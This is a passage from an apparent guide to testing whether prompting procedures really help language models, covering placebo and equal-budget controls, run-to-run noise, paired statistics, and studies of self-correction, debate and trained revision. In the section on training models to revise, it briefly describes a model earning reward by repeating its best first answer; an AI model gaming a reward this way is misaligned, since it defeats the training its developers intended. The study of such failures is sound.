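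İşcan also tried putting the error information into the model's weights by training. One version was trained on 1,964 real examples, each containing a task, a failed program and that program's errors. A placebo version was trained on the same material with the errors shuffled, so that each task had another task's errors. Both versions learned their training examples almost perfectly. On the 40 test tasks, the version trained on real errors solved 8, the same as the untrained baseline in that part of the study, and the version trained on shuffled errors solved 10. A model can therefore learn relevant training material well without solving more tasks.

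A placebo can also be too weak for a fair comparison. In the pilot, the placebo prompt left out the programming task along with the error information, so the model had no description of what to write. Almost any procedure would have beaten it. İşcan found the fault before the main trial and restored the task. Testers can catch this kind of fault quickly by reading a few complete placebo prompts before the first run.

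#### The withdrawn gain

An earlier stage of the same project shows why budgets need checking. İşcan had built a program that decides, after each attempt, which of three sampling settings the model should use next. In a replay of stored attempts at 80 tasks, the best attempt under this program passed 6.0 percentage points more of the public tests than the best attempt under the best single setting, and the difference appeared statistically significant.

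But the program had 12 attempts per task, while each single setting had only 8. More attempts raise the chance of at least one good result, however they are chosen. When İşcan gave both sides 8 attempts, the lead fell to 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the settings at random did 0.2 points better than the program. İşcan withdrew the original claim and kept it on record with the correction.

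The original analysis included a version that also had 12 attempts but chose its settings at random. The program beat that version by only 0.1 points, which was already a warning. The random version was the right control for testing whether learning helped, because it had the same budget as the program and lacked only the ability to learn.

#### What the trial leaves open

The null result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. The project's models had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and much larger models may make better use of an error report. The comparisons between arms depended on the six to eight tasks where the arms had different outcomes, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. İşcan did not test whether the arms were equivalent and does not claim that they were.

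Success meant passing only the public tests, because the hidden tests were planned only if the procedure passed both gates, and it didn't. The budgets matched in the number of programs generated, but not in prompt length or computing time. The arms also ran in a fixed order, although this matters less for a model stored on a researcher's own computer than for one that a provider can change.

It is also unclear how much intervention the baseline involved. The paper says there was none, but elsewhere describes the baseline as the same repair program without updates during the run. This uncertainty affects the comparison with the baseline, but not the comparison with the placebo, where the claim about content failed.

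### Controls that supported the content

A placebo does not always match the real procedure. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues asked models factual questions without letting them look anything up. They then asked the questions again, but started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the first token would have been the whole answer.

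The improvement might have come from starting the response for the model, whatever the token was. To test this, the researchers tried a plausible but wrong first token, taken from the model's own likely choices. Llama-3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, gave these results on three sets of questions for which it had such an alternative:

| Start of the response | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | WebQuestions |
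|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | 66.3% | 35.4% | 38.9% |
| Correct first token | 86.1% | 58.2% | 53.9% |
| Plausible wrong first token | 51.7% | 27.4% | 30.6% |

The correct token raised accuracy by 9 to 23 points and the wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15, in results that include a larger model with 70 billion parameters. A neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:"), tested on the smaller model, changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Completely random tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points across all 16 models. The benefit therefore depended on which token was used.

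These results also show why a placebo can't replace the baseline. On TriviaQA, the model scored 34.4 points higher with the correct token than with the wrong one, but only 19.8 points of that was a gain over the baseline. The rest came from the wrong token lowering the score. A neutral placebo, such as the generic opening, is less likely to mislead the model than a mismatched one.

A judge model graded the answers, and it might have favoured those that began with the correct token. Sok and colleagues compared its verdicts on 200 responses with labels that an author had checked. The judge accepted no wrong answers that had received the cue. It rejected 13 correct answers, nine of which had received the cue, so in this sample its mistakes made the reported effect look smaller.

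The effect of the cue is harder to interpret, because the first letter of a city's name narrows down the possibilities even for someone who doesn't know the answer. To check for this, the researchers paired questions of the same type and tested each question twice, once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had found the two tokens about equally likely. Four models continued more confidently after the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests the models often had some knowledge of the answer that they had failed to use, though the cue probably also helped by narrowing down the possibilities.

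The experimenters took the cue from the answer key, so the study doesn't show that a model can overcome the limit by itself. When they had Llama-3.1 8B try different first characters and choose among the results without the key, it gained little, because it usually chose its own wrong start. A model's promise to "think harder about the first word" is quite different from what the study tested.

### If only the result matters

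The employee can leave out the placebo if she only needs to decide whether to use the numbering prompt. If the prompt gets 95% of the totals right, she may not care whether the numbers, the copying or the extra text is responsible. She still needs the baseline to see whether the prompt helps, and the equal-budget arm to see whether the same amount of computing would do as well without it. With five attempts per list in the equal-budget arm, the trial takes 200 + 1,000 + 200 = 1,400 runs.

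The objection is weaker when someone is choosing what to build or keep, because testing against a placebo can reveal a version of the package that takes less work. Someone who accepted the French dictionary as a package would have kept collecting relevant word pairs, even though unrelated pairs worked as well and the answer template accounted for most of the improvement.

The placebo arm also matters if the claim is about why the procedure works, as the model's claim about numbering is. If copying the codes with "record" in front of each gives equally accurate totals, she can still use either prompt, but she has no reason to tell colleagues that the numbering itself fixed the counts. Adding this arm would take another 200 runs.

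## How many runs are needed, and how to read the numbers

The employee plans to run each arm once on each of 200 lists. If she repeated the trial unchanged, the pass rates would come out somewhat different. She needs to know how much they can vary by chance before she credits numbering with a gain.

### The same model, run again

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with the other requests the provider is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the software picks.

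Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much pass rates vary between repeated runs on 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in real software. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on every task ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a combination, the highest and lowest of the ten pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in one of the agent programs.

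In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Short tasks tend to vary less. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, treats temperature 0 as near-deterministic because only a few items change between runs. Runs can also differ in wording but give the same result. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment at temperature 0, and every version was correct. A numbered list of 300 records is a long answer, so its total can probably vary more than a bare number would, but the employee can only find out by repeating some runs.

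She shouldn't lower the temperature just to get steadier numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because the setting changes the model's behaviour as well as its consistency. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one agent program, DeepSWE-preview passed 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. The trial should use the temperature that the company's staff will use.

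### The counting trial, as unrelated samples and as pairs

Suppose the employee looks at her results after the first 100 lists. The model got 40 totals right with the question alone and 52 with numbering:

| | Right with numbering | Wrong with numbering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the question alone | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong with the question alone | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

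With numbering, 20 lists went from wrong to right and 8 went from right to wrong, for a net gain of 12 points. Some of those changes are just run-to-run variation, which any second attempt would show.

The simplest calculation ignores the fact that both arms used the same lists. The variance of a pass rate $p$ measured on $n$ lists is $p(1-p)/n$, and the variances of two unrelated rates add up. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the gain, is the square root of the sum:

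$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{100}} = \sqrt{0.004896} \approx 0.070.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 13.7 points, to each side. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from −1.7 to 25.7 points, so numbering might do slight harm.

But the arms did share their lists, and the employee can use that. She gives each list a score of +1 if numbering repaired it, −1 if numbering broke it and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. The average score is (20 − 8)/100 = 0.12, the same gain as before. The squared scores average 28/100 = 0.28, so the variance of the scores is 0.28 − 0.12² = 0.2656. The standard error is now

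$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2656}{100}} \approx 0.0515,$$

and 1.96 times that is 10.1 points. The interval runs from 1.9 to 22.1 points and no longer includes zero. It is narrower because some lists are easy in both arms and others hard in both, and that shared difficulty drops out when she compares each list with itself. Miller calls the improvement "free", since it needs no extra runs.

The exact McNemar test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, asks a slightly different question of the same table. It sets aside the 72 lists whose verdict did not change. If numbering made no difference, each of the other 28 would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like 28 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of 20 or more repairs is

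$$\frac{\binom{28}{20} + \binom{28}{21} + \dots + \binom{28}{28}}{2^{28}} = \frac{4{,}791{,}323}{268{,}435{,}456} \approx 0.0178.$$

Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.036. If numbering had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about 3.6% of trials. The probability that numbering has no effect is a different figure, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

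Now suppose she had tried only ten lists, with three repaired and one broken. The gain is larger, at 20 points, but only four lists changed. If repairs and breaks were equally likely, the chance of at least three repairs among those four would be 5/16, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = 0.625. Even four repairs and no breaks would give p = 0.125. At least six lists must change for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and if exactly six change, they must all change in the same direction.

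The result on 100 lists clears that threshold, but it is still undecided under the employee's written rule because the interval includes her 15-point margin. If the second 100 lists came out exactly like the first, p would fall to about 0.002 and the interval would narrow to between 4.9 and 19.1 points. She would then have strong evidence that numbering helps, but she still wouldn't know whether it helps by at least 15 points.

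### More tasks or more runs per task

She could also run the same lists several times. This removes one source of error and leaves another. For $n$ tasks with $K$ runs each, the variance of the average pass rate is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nK}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, because another set might be easier or harder. The second comes from variation between runs on the same task, and it is the only one that extra runs reduce.

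If a model has a 20% chance of passing each of 25 tasks and an 80% chance of passing each of another 25, its average pass rate is 50%. Each task's pass rate is 30 points from that average, so the between-task variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The within-task variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for every task.

| Runs per task | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.09 + 0.16)/50 = 0.0050 | 7.1 points |
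| 5 | (0.09 + 0.032)/50 = 0.00244 | 4.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0.09/50 = 0.0018 | 4.2 points |

Five runs on each of 50 tasks give a standard error of 4.9 points, while the same 250 runs spread over 250 tasks give 3.2. Treating the repeated runs as separate tasks would wrongly give 3.2 for the first design too. The same mistake occurs when related tasks, such as lists generated from one template, are treated as independent. Miller found that accounting for groups of related tasks tripled the standard error on one reading test.

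NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The between-task term disappears if the tester only wants to know accuracy on the fixed set. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the middling level of variation they observed, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Those figures cover only run-to-run noise on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show how many runs would establish an improvement on other tasks, which is what most users care about.

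Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than the table suggests, because the relevant between-task variance is then the variance of the gain from task to task, which is often small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise usually exceeded task noise in paired comparisons. On a test with 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and 2 to 4 points in a paired one averaged over many runs.

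The employee's program can generate new lists without extra work, so she should use her budget to test more lists rather than repeat the same ones. Someone with 50 tasks that experts took months to write has good reason to run each one several times.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A pass rate can sound much better or much worse depending on how many times the model tries. If attempts are independent, a model with a 40% pass rate fails five in a row with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, so it succeeds at least once in five attempts 92% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so staff who use it to process ten files a day would have at least one wrong total on about two days out of three.

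Researchers write "pass@k" for at least one success in $k$ attempts and "pass^k" for success in all of them. The company has no answer key for picking out the correct total when attempts disagree, so it needs pass^k.

Neither can be worked out from the average pass rate when tasks differ in difficulty. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks per attempt in one agent program. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% of them all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the model solved some tasks reliably and others almost never. To get such figures, a tester runs each task $m$ times, counts the successes $c$, and averages over the tasks

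$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

If a model passes a task in nine of ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only passes, so pass^5 for that task is 50%.

A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Suppose numbering gives 20 correct totals in a row. As with the hidden tests, a true failure rate of $f$ would allow such a streak with probability $(1-f)^{20}$. Setting that to 5% and solving gives

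$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

Twenty successes without a failure are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Bringing that bound below 5% takes 59 successes without a failure. The employee's standard for "overcome", 190 right out of 200, is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%. If she needs to be confident that the rate is below 5%, she has to require a higher score or test more lists.

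With no failures, $p(1-p)$ is zero, so the usual formula for error bars gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software computes, or a Bayesian one. The interval of 1.9 to 22.1 points for the counting trial rests on the same kind of approximation, so its lower end is not exact. The McNemar calculation doesn't have this weakness.

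### How many lists to plan for

The number of lists depends mostly on the smallest gain worth detecting. Miller's formula for a paired comparison can be written as

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, v}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is that gain and $v$ is the variance of the per-list scores. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, which statisticians call its power. With $v = 0.27$, as in the first 100 lists, the formula gives:

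| True gain | Lists needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 53 |
| 15 points | 95 |
| 10 points | 212 |
| 5 points | 848 |
| 2 points | about 5,300 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many lists. If there are no paired results yet, Wang's rule of thumb is to use $p(1-p)$ for $v$, where $p$ is the pass rate in one arm. The employee's pilot pass rate of 40% would have given 0.24, close to the 0.27 she found. The rule comes from comparisons between models, so it is only a starting point for comparing prompts.

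The table assumes that the tester wants to rule out a gain of zero. The employee wants to rule out a gain below 15 points, so for her $\delta$ is the distance between the true gain and 15. If numbering really raises the pass rate from 40% to 70%, the distance is 15 points. She then needs about 157 lists even if the results in the two arms are unrelated, which raises $v$ to 0.45, so her 200 are enough. If the true gain is 20 points, the distance is only 5, and she needs 850 or more. She may reasonably decide that such a close case isn't worth settling.

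### When the difference is not significant

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. The ten-list trial, for example, had p = 0.625 and a measured gain of 20 points. If the true gain is 12 points, even a trial with 100 lists will fail to reach significance more than a third of the time.

To conclude that numbering has no *useful* effect, the employee has to show that the whole interval lies below the smallest gain she cares about. Her refutation rule already requires this. A result of 2 points would refute her prediction if the interval ran from −5 to 9, but would be inconclusive if it ran from −20 to 24. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows the same logic, with bounds fixed in advance for what counts as equivalent. It also has two checks that she could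 copy. The first compares two samples from the same model, where the method should find no difference, and she could do this by running the baseline twice. The second tests a change with a known effect, which the method should detect, and she could do this by letting the model use a line-counting program.

A related mistake is to compare each arm only with the baseline. Suppose that in the placebo arm, where the model copies the codes without numbering them, it gets 50 of the 100 lists right. It fixes 19 lists that it got wrong in the baseline and gets 9 wrong that it had got right, which gives a p-value of 0.087. Numbering is then "significant" and copying is not, even though the two arms differ by only two correct lists out of 100. To find out whether the numbers matter, she has to compare numbering with the placebo directly, list by list.

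### Three ways to find a gain that isn't there

A threshold of 0.05 lets through about one useless procedure in twenty. If the employee tries ten useless wordings, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest fix is to divide the threshold by the number of wordings. With ten, she would need p < 0.005, and the numbering result of 0.036 would not qualify. Or she can pick the best wording on one set of lists and test only that one on new lists.

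When there are many comparisons, dividing the threshold can hide real effects. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$, and accepts it and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%, under fairly general conditions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this method to the study's main tests and labels the others exploratory.

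Stopping when the result looks good has a similar effect. The employee planned 200 lists and looked after 100. If she stops there because p is 0.036, but would otherwise have continued, she has two chances of a false alarm instead of one. With no real effect, two equally spaced looks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%, and five raise it to about 14%. She can avoid this by finishing all 200 lists whatever she sees. To keep the option of stopping early, she can plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold. For two looks, requiring p < 0.029 at each keeps the overall rate at about 5%, so 0.036 would not have justified stopping.

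Reporting only the best of several runs can produce an apparent gain when nothing has changed. Qwen3-32B averaged 22.3% in the ten repeats at temperature 0 described above. A tester who got the 19.8% run first, changed an irrelevant word in the prompt and later reported the 25.2% run would claim an improvement of 5.4 points. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand, giving every arm the same number, and reporting the average of all runs with the lowest and highest scores.

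### Current guidance on reporting

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper advises evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number of items with a power calculation where possible, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent. It also asks them to state how they combined repeated trials, because the average, the majority answer and "at least one success" measure different things. It sets no minimum number of runs and leaves evaluations of agents to other guidance.

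NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and what their statistical method assumes. In March 2026, the agency was still collecting comments on a separate draft about benchmark practice. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

Miller recommends the standard formula for error bars, with large tests in mind, while Bowyer and colleagues would avoid it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Both would analyse paired results as pairs. Miller also suggests printing the number of questions beside each score and reporting a separate interval for the difference between two arms.

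Reporting the gain with its own interval prevents a common misreading. In the counting trial, the Wilson intervals are 31% to 50% for the question alone and 42% to 62% for numbering. Because these overlap, a reader who saw only them might conclude that the trial had found no gain. The employee should therefore report a gain of 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 22. She should add that the trial used 100 lists, with one run per list in each arm, and that numbering corrected the answer on 20 lists and introduced an error on 8. If she took these figures halfway through the trial, she must report that too.

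## What trials of self-correction have found

Self-correction, in which a model checks its answers and fixes its mistakes, is probably the most common remedy in models' claims about overcoming their limits. In most trials, the model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer, and then answers again with the critique included in its input. It can repeat this process more than once.

The results depend heavily on what information the model can use to critique its answer. In intrinsic self-correction, it has only the question and its own earlier text. Other methods add outside feedback, such as a failed test, an error message or a search result. Developers can also train a model to revise its answers well. A model's claim that it checks its answers could refer to any of these.

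### The 2023 re-analysis

Early studies reported large gains from prompting alone, including about 7 points on school mathematics and 15 on common-sense questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the experimenters had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model never saw the key, but the experimenters ended the loop whenever an answer was right, so the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

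Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this rule, for up to two rounds. They used school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

| | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
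| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The stopping rule can produce a gain even if the critiques are worthless. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that picks at random among the untried options whenever its last answer doesn't match the key would, on average, fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its critiques.

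Without the key, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the same questions. The researchers attribute the drop to wrong options that often look relevant and to the request for a critique, which pushes the model towards choosing another option. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also did worse after revising, with each of three critique prompts. Some of the drops are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4's fall from 82% to 80%, a difference of four questions, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 100 or 200 questions per set.

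Another early gain came from a weak first prompt. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a writing task with set constraints, but the critique prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision and 75.1% after it.

These are results for the models of 2023. The faults in the experiments are still worth looking for in newer trials.

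### Debate and majority voting

In a related method, several copies of a model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. Early work on such debates had reported gains over a single answer, but a debate also produces more answers. Huang and colleagues compared it with a plain majority vote, using GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test:

| Method | Answers generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
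| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Majority vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Majority vote | 9 | 88.2% |

With nine answers each, the vote beat the debate by 5.2 points.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, repeated the comparison with 23 newer, mostly small models and four kinds of question. A single answer was right 80.4% of the time on average, a nine-answer debate 84.4%, and a vote over nine answers 84.8%. Voting was reliably better than debate only on the common-sense questions, by 2.3 points. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because each copy had to read the others' answers. Debate had looked 1.8 points worse than voting until the researchers found that some debates had overflowed the models' context windows. The same fault could distort other comparisons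 between long and short procedures, so it is worth checking for.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation, treating the debaters' average accuracy as a martingale, a quantity whose expected value in the next round equals its present value. Discussion leads copies to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't raise the expected average by itself, and any gain over a single answer comes from combining several answers. Real debates don't fit this pattern exactly. In Ferreira and colleagues' transcripts, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but voting over the same number of answers was still at least as accurate.

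### Repaired and broken answers

Revision raises accuracy only if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. If $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-A)\,r - A\,b.$$

Suppose that when the delivery company's model rechecks its totals, it repairs 30% of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones. Over 200 lists, the effect depends on where it starts:

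| Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (40%) | 36 of 120 | 4 of 80 | 112 (56%) |
| 140 (70%) | 18 of 60 | 7 of 140 | 151 (75.5%) |
| 180 (90%) | 6 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 177 (88.5%) |

The model is equally good at revising in each row, but at 90% it has few errors left to repair and many right answers to break. The gain is zero when $A = r/(r+b)$, which is about 86% here. A model that starts at 95% has to repair its errors at 19 times the rate at which it breaks its right answers to keep its accuracy from falling.

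A model that is already accurate can gain little from self-correction, even if it changes none of its right answers to wrong ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, which would raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) measured how often 29 open models corrected wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones when revising their work on three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.1 70B started at 89.3% accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but got 5.4% of its right answers wrong on revision, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On GSM8K math problems, Llama 3.1 8B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and got 19.1% of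 its right answers wrong on revision, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started at 17.4%. Asking models more forcefully to change their answers made the results worse on the reading questions.

The 17.4% is suspiciously low. The same model scored about 82% on a smaller sample of GSM8K in another study, so something probably lowered its first-attempt score here. A token limit is one possible cause. In another of this study's GSM8K runs, with a different model, about half of the first attempts hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before the model had finished reasoning. A second attempt can then improve the score simply by giving the model more tokens, much as it did in 2023 by giving the model better instructions.

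The transcripts also need checking when a trial finds that revision did no harm. OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right before revision and the same 533 afterwards. The program kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked to change it, and in almost every run the model either voted to keep it or gave no clear verdict. The unchanged score is therefore very little evidence of how well the model would revise.

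### CorrectBench

The broadest comparison of methods is CorrectBench, which Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference. It covers 11 methods on common-sense, mathematical and programming tasks, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. These are average scores across several models on three of the datasets:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
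|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 86.5% | 75.1% | 18.6% |
| Step-by-step answer, no revision | 92.0% | 72.6% | 16.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification (the model asks itself check questions) | 92.2% | 79.3% | 37.4% |
| Self-Refine (critique and revision) | 91.7% | 81.8% | 40.7% |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6% | 65.0% | 19.3% |
| Reflexion with tools | 89.9% | 81.4% | 26.9% |
| RARR (searches for evidence, then revises) | 88.9% | 82.8% | 36.8% |

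Several of these methods use no outside information and still beat the plain answer, which contradicts a blanket claim that intrinsic self-correction fails. On GSM8K, however, asking for steps from the start gained almost as much as the best revision method. The large gains on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, may be partly an artefact. The first answers averaged 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options, which suggests that the prompt or the scoring program lowered their scores.

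Differences in token use make the comparison harder to interpret. On a sample of MATH problems, a plain answer took 791 tokens and was right 68.5% of the time, while Chain-of-Verification took 2,019 tokens and was right 75.0% of the time. A user could get two or three plain answers for about the same number of tokens. CorrectBench didn't test voting among plain answers, so it can't show whether that would be a better use of the tokens. RARR used fewer tokens than a plain answer (533, plus 89 for search) over two calls, and was right 76.3% of the time.

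Tie and colleagues also measured repairs and breakages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder sets. Chain-of-Verification repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones, so by the formula above it should help a model whose initial accuracy is below about 84%. RARR repaired 47.1% and broke 4.5%, which raises that threshold to about 91%. The researchers conclude that the extra methods add little and take more time for models that already reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.

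Reflexion scored 22 points higher on GSM8K when it had tools to give it outside information. But feedback doesn't help every model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write provably correct programs while a proof checker reported its failures. In the training logs, 242 attempts passed the first time, and the model later repaired 14 of the 558 that failed. İşcan's small code-writing models did no better with real error reports than with a placebo.

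### Second looks by reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer early in their written working and then recheck it, in passages that begin with phrases such as "wait" or "let me double-check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight such models. They used another model to mark every point where an answer appeared, then compared each answer with the next. Human readers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks.

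More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That gain may justify the extra tokens when errors have serious consequences, but it is smaller than a reader would expect from the amount of visible checking.

The measure leaves out checking that happens before the first complete answer. If a model corrects an error halfway through a derivation, that doesn't count as self-correction, although the user benefits. So the study shows only that rechecking a finished answer adds little.

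d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did look at changes of course in the middle of the working. They trained small Qwen and Llama models to reason and examined more than a million responses. A change of strategy appeared in about 6% of them, usually alongside lower accuracy. On mathematics, their smallest model was right in 14.4% of responses with a change and 32.7% without. Most of that gap could reflect harder problems, but responses with a change were still about 8 points less accurate when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Even then, an attempt that is already going badly may be what prompts the change, so the changes themselves may do no harm.

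Prompted reconsideration did better in the same study. When the researchers ran the smallest model again with a cue to reconsider, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 answers, about 23% of the wrong ones, and spoiled 23,500, about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose only because most of the first answers were wrong. At a starting accuracy much above 50%, the same rates would have lowered it.

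### Training a model to revise

If the weakness lies in how models revise, training might fix it. But training tends to fail when it simply gives a model two attempts at each problem and rewards it if the second is right, because the model can get the same reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called SCoRe to avoid this. In the first stage, they reward the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the untrained model would write. In the second stage, they reward both attempts and add a bonus to the second,

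$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is positive for a repair and negative for a breakage, and $\alpha$ sets its size. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave these results:

| Version of the model | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Trained on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
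| Trained with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The paper reports that self-correction improved by 15.6 points, from an 11.2-point loss in accuracy after revision to a 4.4-point gain. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Revision spoiled a right answer on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

SCoRe's final answers were correct on 64.4% of problems, against 61.8% for a model with ordinary training. The difference is 13 problems in 500, which could be chance, and SCoRe needs two attempts to get there. The paper's comparison at an equal budget of 32 answers per problem is more favourable. A majority vote over 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 first answers and 16 revisions raised it by 10.5. So trained revision added about three points beyond what extra attempts gave,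 on one older model and one kind of problem.

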